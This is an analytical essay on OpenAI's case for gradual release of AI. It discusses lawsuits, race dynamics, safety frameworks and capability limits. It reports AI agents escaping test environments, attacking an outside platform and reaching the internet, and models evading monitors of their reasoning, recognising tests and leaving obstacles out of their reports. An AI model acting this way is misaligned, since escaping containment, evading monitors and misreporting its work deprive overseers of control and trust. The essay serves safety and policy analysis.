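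The attack happened during testing, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model most responsible for it, so even a perfectly cautious release policy wouldn't have prevented it. Altman's essay had also suggested independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power. The incident makes those suggestions more important than the essay's advice about release, because a capable agent can affect the outside world as soon as its developer runs it.

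The Hugging Face incident helps Altman's case in one way, because it shows that secret models can harm outsiders. Sudden, the imaginary developer that keeps its first four models secret, had seemed to avoid such harm with those models. If Sudden had run similar tests with the same flaws, its agents might have broken into the same platform, and Sudden would have had less experience of dealing with misbehaving agents.

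OpenAI learned its most important lesson of 2026 from a model it had not released to the public. A developer that only tested its models and published what went wrong could have learned the same thing. The incident therefore supports running weaker systems before stronger ones, but gives little support to the claim that the public has to use the weaker ones.

Public release may be safer than testing in some respects. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Because testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, tests may need stronger containment than a public product does. But the public uses a model far more than testers do.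 If the public gave agents 1,000 times as many comparable tasks as OpenAI's testers did, a 100-fold reduction in the rate of incidents would still leave ten times as many incidents.

### The DealBook defence and California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its work. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the tests' social value. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents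 were cyberattacks.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. If he is right, OpenAI could have prevented the failure with what it already knew, which weakens the premise that developers have to learn about risks from experience. Altman has said the incident surprised him, especially the way the agents found one another and coordinated. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, but it could have predicted that a model trained to persist and to attack software might test the limits of its enclosure.

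OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties. Lawsuits can make companies correct mistakes and compensate the people they harm, but there would be no lawsuit after an irreversible failure.

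Two days after California sued, Altman and Brockman appeared at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. Infobae reports that Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected California's description of it. He said a member of the security team wrote to him at the time that they had never seen anything like the incident in their career. He defended iterative deployment as the only known way to make AI safe, arguing that some risks appear only when a system is exposed to the outside world.

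This is a weak defence of iterative deployment, because the agents reached the outside world when OpenAI had meant to keep them contained. Altman might answer that this proves his point, since no test environment is perfectly sealed and developers should find that out with weaker models. But that is a reason to test weaker models in much better enclosures, and it doesn't favour public release.

Altman also told the audience that it "would be very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. ChatGPT had come out almost exactly four years earlier. He defended the method OpenAI had used over those years but said it had to change, and he wanted more caution and shared safety standards.

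### The harms Altman would accept

In October 2026, Politico's podcast *Decoded* asked Altman where he disagreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's control over their own use of it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff". Dnews reports that he would reject a deal guaranteeing no large cyberattacks, scams or other misuse. He would not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control over AI.

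This distinction is mostly about the size of a harm, whereas the three kinds of error differ in who can recover from them. Under Altman's distinction, a large cyberattack on hospitals might be acceptable because society would recover, even though some of the patients would not. He could defend this by pointing to cars, which few people would ban even though they kill many people every year. But drivers accept some of that risk when they choose to drive, whereas people who lose their savings to an AI-assisted scam may never have used AI.

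It is also hard to tell in advance which mistakes can be corrected, because the same model might cause scams or escape control. When OpenAI started its tests in the summer of 2026, it expected to learn how well some models could hack, and it didn't expect them to take over one of its own research clusters. A developer needs good evidence about what a model will do to know that it can cause only acceptable harm, but gradual release is supposed to provide that evidence through failures.

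Altman told Fortune that a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI hadn't taken such a risk and wouldn't. He gave no figure that he would accept. Small risks of an irreversible failure add up, even if each might seem reasonable to take. If a developer builds ten models and each has a 1 percent chance of causing such a failure, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, which is nearly the level that Altman rejected.

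### Losing influence without a clear mistake

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system attacking them or seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and judgement, these institutions will have less reason to serve people.

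A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in keeping its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If these taxes provide 60 percent of its revenue and that share falls by three percentage points a year, it will be 15 percent after 15 years. No single budget would look like a disaster, but the government would by then depend mostly on the owners of AI systems, who could use their wealth to shape its laws and the media, making it still harder for everyone else to object.

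Each step in handing work to AI might be easy to reverse on its own. A company can rehire its accountants, and a ministry can return decisions to its staff. But a company that does this alone will have higher costs than its rivals, and a country that does it alone may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent even if every AI system does what its operator asks, so solving alignment as OpenAI defines it wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

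A slow loss of human influence is a serious problem for the case for gradual release, because it gives a developer no incident to investigate and no faulty model to withdraw. Gradual change may even make the loss easier to accept, since people get used to each step. But a slow process also gives people more time to notice where it is leading, and they can try to stop it as long as they have votes and property. Capable and honest AI advisers might help them understand what is happening.

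To respond in time, people would need to track how much influence humans still have over the economy, culture and government, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. A country could, for example, publish how much of its national income goes to workers and how many official decisions no person has reviewed. It could also set limits for both measures in advance, but it would have to do so while its voters could still enforce them.

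## Competition, revenue and the effect of release on the race

Competition between companies makes it hard to take work back from AI, and it may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. A successful product attracts rivals and investors, who speed up the field. Gradual release gives society more time to prepare only if it adds more time than is lost to this faster development.

### The oil company comparison

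Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made this objection in March 2023. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, but would also wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at a single moment, whether that moment is still in the future, and why the company plans to keep drilling until then. Alexander thought OpenAI's essay had the same problem, because OpenAI promised to be responsible later without planning to change what it was doing now.

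The two cases differ in that every bit of warming does some harm, while a chatbot may do almost none. Alexander answered that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", because the research and money behind them make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty, as the forecasts he cited implied, they would have to work 2.5 times as fast to get the same amount done. If they had sixteen years, they would have to work only 1.25 times as fast, and having better models to study might well speed them up that much.

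He also reconstructed an argument for racing. Suppose the more responsible companies are two years ahead of the less responsible ones. Slowing down would give researchers two more years to study whatever systems exist at the time, which would be chatbots now but the systems that matter most if the companies wait until just before AI becomes dangerous. On this view, they should keep racing and slow down later.

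But the argument requires the lead to last. Alexander pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. If a two-year lead shrinks by a third each year, about three months remain after five years. By 2026 OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The argument also requires companies to use their lead to work on safety when they could use it to sell products.

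Alexander considered one more reason to hurry, which is that a frightening incident might persuade governments and companies to act, and would be much more useful five years before a dangerous superintelligence than five months before. The Hugging Face attack was partly such an incident, since OpenAI paused training and later called for common limits. But Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company within another six months, which is close to the five months in Alexander's bad case.

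### How rivals reacted to ChatGPT

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, citing the New York Times, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams to develop and release AI products. Google planned more than 20 such products for 2023. According to The Decoder, it also wanted to add generative AI within months to all of its major services with more than a billion users.

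Smaller companies hurried too. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, describes thousands of companies rapidly adding the new models to their operations. One signatory, Benjamin Kuipers, thought the big developers were competing so intensely because they feared the winner would take everything.

Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" over Google's Gemini. He told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. Fortune (2025) judged that OpenAI couldn't afford to slow down, because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep its subscription revenue growing. A company that times its launches to respond to a rival has less freedom to wait until it has learned from its last model.

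### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had worried about starting an arms race, and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this delay as a costly signal. A costly signal is a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it breaks its promise, which makes the promise easier to believe. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that by holding Claude back until another company had a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. They compared this with the system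 card OpenAI published for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and tests. A system card can be very informative, but publishing one costs a developer much less than giving up months of sales.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. His complaint suggests that directors could expect trouble for publicly criticising OpenAI's release policy. The dispute was part of the background to the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023.

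Anthropic's delay made its promises more credible, but it didn't prevent the race. If OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to beat a competitor, as one account claims, the delay may not even have slowed the race. Still, waiting didn't ruin Anthropic. The company reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although the two companies count revenue differently. So a developer can recover from a delay of some months, at least when it still has investors and a good model.

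In April 2026 Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card but gave only selected partners access, so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers caught up. The next month OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its own programme for defenders. Rivals may therefore copy each other's restrictions as well as each other's products, though the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

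### Would someone else have done it?

Altman's first premise is that nobody can stop AGI forever. To answer the objection that its releases sped up the race, OpenAI needs the much stronger claim that other companies would have released similar systems at about the same time.

Other developers could also build large language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists models of roughly GPT-3's size that developers had announced in the 20 months after GPT-3. They came from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft working with Nvidia, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China. But some of these developers may have built such large models because GPT-3 had worked so well. If so, OpenAI had already helped to speed up the field before ChatGPT.

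There is less evidence that others were about to release a popular chatbot. Google's executives were still publicly cautious about adding new AI features in December 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), and Anthropic was deliberately waiting. Google's reaction supports both sides, since it shows that the company could move quickly but did so only because of ChatGPT.

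Suppose that without ChatGPT, the next popular chatbot would have appeared *h* months later and AGI would have arrived *d* months later. Releasing ChatGPT then gave the public *h* − *d* more months of experience with chatbots before AGI, but left everyone *d* fewer months in total to prepare.

| Delay to a popular chatbot without ChatGPT (*h*) | Delay to AGI without ChatGPT (*d*) | Change in public experience before AGI | Total preparation time lost |
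|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months more | 3 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months more | 12 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 18 months less | 24 months |

Nobody knows the real values. But if another company would have launched a chatbot within months, OpenAI deserves little blame for the race and little credit for giving society a head start. The bottom row, in which release clearly backfires, applies only if ChatGPT started a much faster race than a rival's chatbot would have. That is possible, since ChatGPT's sudden popularity surprised even OpenAI.

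Alignment researchers lose more from a shorter timeline than the public does. They can study models without a popular chatbot, so many of them gain little from the extra months of public experience.

### The caps and the nonprofit

In the 2023 essay, Altman offered OpenAI's structure as a reason to trust it under commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's founders had thought a nonprofit was the safest kind of organisation to build AGI, in contrast to Google's for-profit laboratory. Not For Private Gain, an open letter defending nonprofit control, quotes Altman saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

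The restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the caps on returns. Before then, someone who invested $10 million in the first round could earn at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Shareholders now keep all of their gains. The old cap was so high that it mattered mainly if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is also when investors would be most tempted to accept a dangerous release.

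The nonprofit kept its control, a decision OpenAI said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. So a board with a duty to the mission can still overrule the business. But the OpenAI Foundation pays for its charitable work out of its $130 billion stake in the company. If a long pause cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion. It has a better reason than most shareholders to accept such a loss, but it still has a financial interest in avoiding one.

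### Revenue

OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to an unnamed person cited by The Straits Times. OpenAI declined to comment. If a pause had delayed all of that growth by three months, the company would have earned about $6.7 billion.

Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which usually multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, have varied much more. Reports in September put the figure near $70 billion, but documents shared with OpenAI's investors put it close to $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the higher figure to investors who took an unconfirmed $40 billion for August and added growth of 70 percent. In Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter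 says instead that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

Altman has sometimes acted against this pressure. OpenAI put off selling its shares to the public until 2027, and in September Altman said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety. Anthropic was aiming to list its shares in November.

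### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. In May 2024, it compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before this testing began. One person said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared in advance, and company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. That agreement was sensible, because a test can inform a launch decision only if someone is willing to act on the result. OpenAI denied cutting corners but promised to allow more time in future.

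A year later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days to evaluate some new models. One tester called this "reckless" and said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. Automated tests can do a lot quickly, so fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing. But people still need time to investigate strange results, and outside experts need time to design tests for new abilities.

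Testing time hasn't fallen steadily. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compared how long outside testers had with different models and found that GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period among recent ones. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o lasted only a week.

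### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's broadest reply is that keeping AI from the public would concentrate power. Altman and Pachocki argue that widely shared power makes societies more resilient and free. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman said in August 2026 that "people [should] deeply control the future", meaning that society, not a few companies, should steer AI. The risk of concentrated power is a serious reason to accept some extra speed, since a slow transition controlled by one company could also end badly. But it supports giving people access to each model more strongly than it supports building the next one quickly.

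OpenAI can also reply that revenue pays for research. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said revenue had closely followed computing capacity, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Safety researchers need some of that capacity. But revenue also pays for more capable models, so it helps safety only if safety research gets enough of it, and the Superalignment team apparently didn't get enough.

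Keeping every model secret might make the race worse, because companies tend to imagine that their rivals are further ahead than they really are. Release gives everyone some information, but not enough. At the DealBook Summit, a day before Anthropic's expected listing, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He complained about a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap.

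His solution is shared standards, and a simple example shows why they might help. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 10 if both wait for better safeguards and at 4 if neither does. If only one waits, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. Both companies prefer to wait together, but each will wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Inspections could give them that confidence. But if going ahead alone is worth 12, each company does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so they need penalties as well as inspections.

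OpenAI has asked for agreement among companies since at least November 2025, when it wanted leading developers to adopt "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", Das reports. A year later, it proposed rules without specifying who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A few hours before that proposal, Amodei called for a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Amodei's version is more likely to work if companies are as tempted to go ahead alone as OpenAI's own description of competition suggests.

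### Does OpenAI's motive matter?

Alexander wondered whether OpenAI was just a normal company that wanted to make money and published nice statements to disarm its critics. He resisted that conclusion and welcomed the essay's commitments. But he wanted OpenAI to make them more precise, for instance by specifying who decides that a rival is close enough to AGI for OpenAI to stop competing and help it.

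Even if OpenAI cared only about money, releasing weaker systems first could be the safest policy. Altman's motives don't determine whether people adapt to AI or whether lessons from one model apply to the next, and a sincere company could be wrong about both. The revenue from releases is a reason to look for evidence from outside OpenAI, since the company chooses much of what the public learns about its models.

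Motive matters more for the sixth premise, because it is a promise by OpenAI to hold back a profitable model if the danger becomes too great. Outsiders have to judge whether the company would give up the money.

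## When OpenAI says it would hold back

Altman's promise to hold back is a single sentence in the 2023 essay, which says OpenAI "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. This commits the company to very little, because it doesn't specify who weighs the benefits against the harms or how the plans would change. The promise also covers only deployment, so OpenAI could keep it by using its best models only inside the company, which is where it was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

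The balance of benefits and harms is also an odd trigger for caution, because the two tend to grow together. Suppose one model does 100 units of good and 10 of harm, and its successor does 1,000 of good and 100 of harm. The harm has grown tenfold, but so has the net benefit, so the sentence wouldn't require OpenAI to change its plans.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has more specific rules in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses the framework to test models for dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards they need. If a model's risk is unacceptable, OpenAI promises to delay the release or add safeguards until the risk is lower.

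The Framework has two main levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Under the April 2025 version, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself or attack well-protected targets with little or no human help.

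These levels depend on what a model can do, not on how useful it is, so they avoid the problem with weighing benefits against harms. But OpenAI can still release a model that reaches Critical once OpenAI itself judges the safeguards to be good enough.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes some sense for misuse, because if criminals can already use a rival's model to write malware, OpenAI prevents little by withholding a similar one. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because each uncontrolled model is a separate danger. If a rival's model has a 1 percent chance of escaping and OpenAI releases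 another with the same chance, the total risk nearly doubles.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its next model, Astra. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights.

In September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, its first for any model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI released the model on 3 September anyway. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the public would get Astra, but only a limited group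 of testers could use its full power.

Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI's approach fits the argument for gradual release better because ordinary people can use the new model and learn what it is like. But it relies on the public version refusing every dangerous request. If the model refuses 99.9 percent of a million malicious requests, a thousand still succeed. Anthropic relied instead on its partners being trustworthy, which is easier to check, though a partner can still leak or misuse the model.

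### The September pause and the model OpenAI shelved

Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

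OpenAI patched the flaws, barred internet access, and on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, resumed internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later, on 23 October.

OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than that they had found no route at all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. An agent could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting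 its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause was short. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 6 percent in that time. But OpenAI used the pause to find and fix faults, which matters more than how long it lasted. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model that autumn, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

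OpenAI also withheld a finished model. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company cancelled the release of Astra's successor on the eve of its annual developer conference because the model had done worse in safety tests. The successor was GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, blamed "alignment failures" and noted that OpenAI released a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead. Of everything OpenAI did in 2026, this is the best evidence that it will keep its promise to hold back, because it gave up a product it could have sold after its own tests went badly.

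About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on recently disclosed Chrome flaws in which the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity even though it couldn't break into a fully protected target in another test. It was also the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

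OpenAI responded with tighter limits, which it says make the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It also built a central system, Control Room, to monitor its models and stop them if necessary. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) states that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

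### A case for safety before training

Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't copy its own weights out of the company, then give the evidence and let critics look for flaws in it.

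Altman had written in 2023 that independent review before training might become important "at some point". His UN statement is stronger, because it makes training depend on the safety case. Unlike in a review before release, the developer has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. It must either predict the model's behaviour from earlier ones or show that its containment would hold whatever the model did. The second argument is hard to believe without a lot of testing, because OpenAI's agents escaped from its research environments that autumn.

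Somebody other than the developer should also examine the case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations, which are a step towards this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research looks for attempts to undermine developers and asks whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

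OpenAI says assessors can get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each study needs. In September, Altman had promised "employee level" access. In an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

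These restrictions matter because the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack didn't know what another team had already seen. An assessor reading staff messages might have noticed this, but one who received only the model and its training data probably wouldn't have.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI approves the team members in many cases, and that METR's study will be narrower than METR proposed in October. OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it was and wasn't able to examine, so readers of its reports can at least judge how far to trust a clean result. OpenAI still decides whether to train or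 release a model.

### The November proposals

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities, and that none exceed it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They want the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why.

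In 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on capability growth, which would still let AI eventually reach any level. The 2026 proposal goes further because it would limit the level itself, which could stop AI from advancing beyond it. But the 2023 version also included an international inspection body, and the 2026 proposal does not.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) repeats Reuters' complaint that Pachocki doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he also didn't set a first limit or a date. A week later Altman and Brockman filled only one of these gaps by choosing monitorability, but they didn't say what would count as passing. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details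 would matter a lot.

### How perplexity works

Both proposals rely partly on perplexity. To measure it, a developer has the model read a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ that it gave to the tokens that really came next:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

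A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four equally likely words. A model that gives half the correct words a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI's figures are below 1 because it publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal computer code. The table converts these figures, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

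| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The first OpenAI model to produce "groundbreaking results" in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The models differ greatly in ability but only slightly in score. A model that already predicts the easy tokens can improve only on the hard ones, and predicting those may require understanding what the code is for. Pachocki also points out that some of the text is impossible to predict. Nobody knows how much, so the lowest possible score is also unknown. As models approach it, each small improvement may correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

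Limiting perplexity has an advantage over the usual proposal of limiting computing power. If researchers find a better training method, a developer can build a more capable model without exceeding a limit on computing power. A limit on perplexity would prevent this, as long as the method improves pretraining.

Perplexity's main weakness as a measure is that it leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little on OpenAI's graph. In those years OpenAI trained its models to reason at length and to work as agents. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, it could still have built most of what it built up to the end of 2025. Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but in a period like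 that one the limits would have to depend mostly on the other measurements, which he doesn't name.

Comparing companies' models is also difficult because they may split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 1/4. If it treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it has predicted the word equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing one of its models on OpenAI's data, using OpenAI's way of splitting text, and the model scored 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that others could average the prediction error over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Developers would still have to agree on a secret test passage, because a model that has seen the passage in training will predict it far too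 well.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds human intelligence. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it compares models only with other models, while a human IQ score compares people with other people. OpenAI hasn't explained how far above human intelligence a model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 would be.

### Is monitorability falling?

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses other AI systems to check it for signs of bad behaviour. This works only if a model has to write down a harmful plan to carry it out. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, more advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

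OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, with separate tests for ordinary conditions and for conditions that give the model a reason to evade the monitor. InfoQ summarises the result as a substantial decline in monitorability. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evasion than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI wrote more generally in its 30 November proposal that models have become "increasingly difficult to monitor" as they have become more capable. Pachocki expects this to get worse in the next range of perplexity. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but the company would have little reason to exaggerate it.

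Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape "for now", but he sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to reverse the decline.

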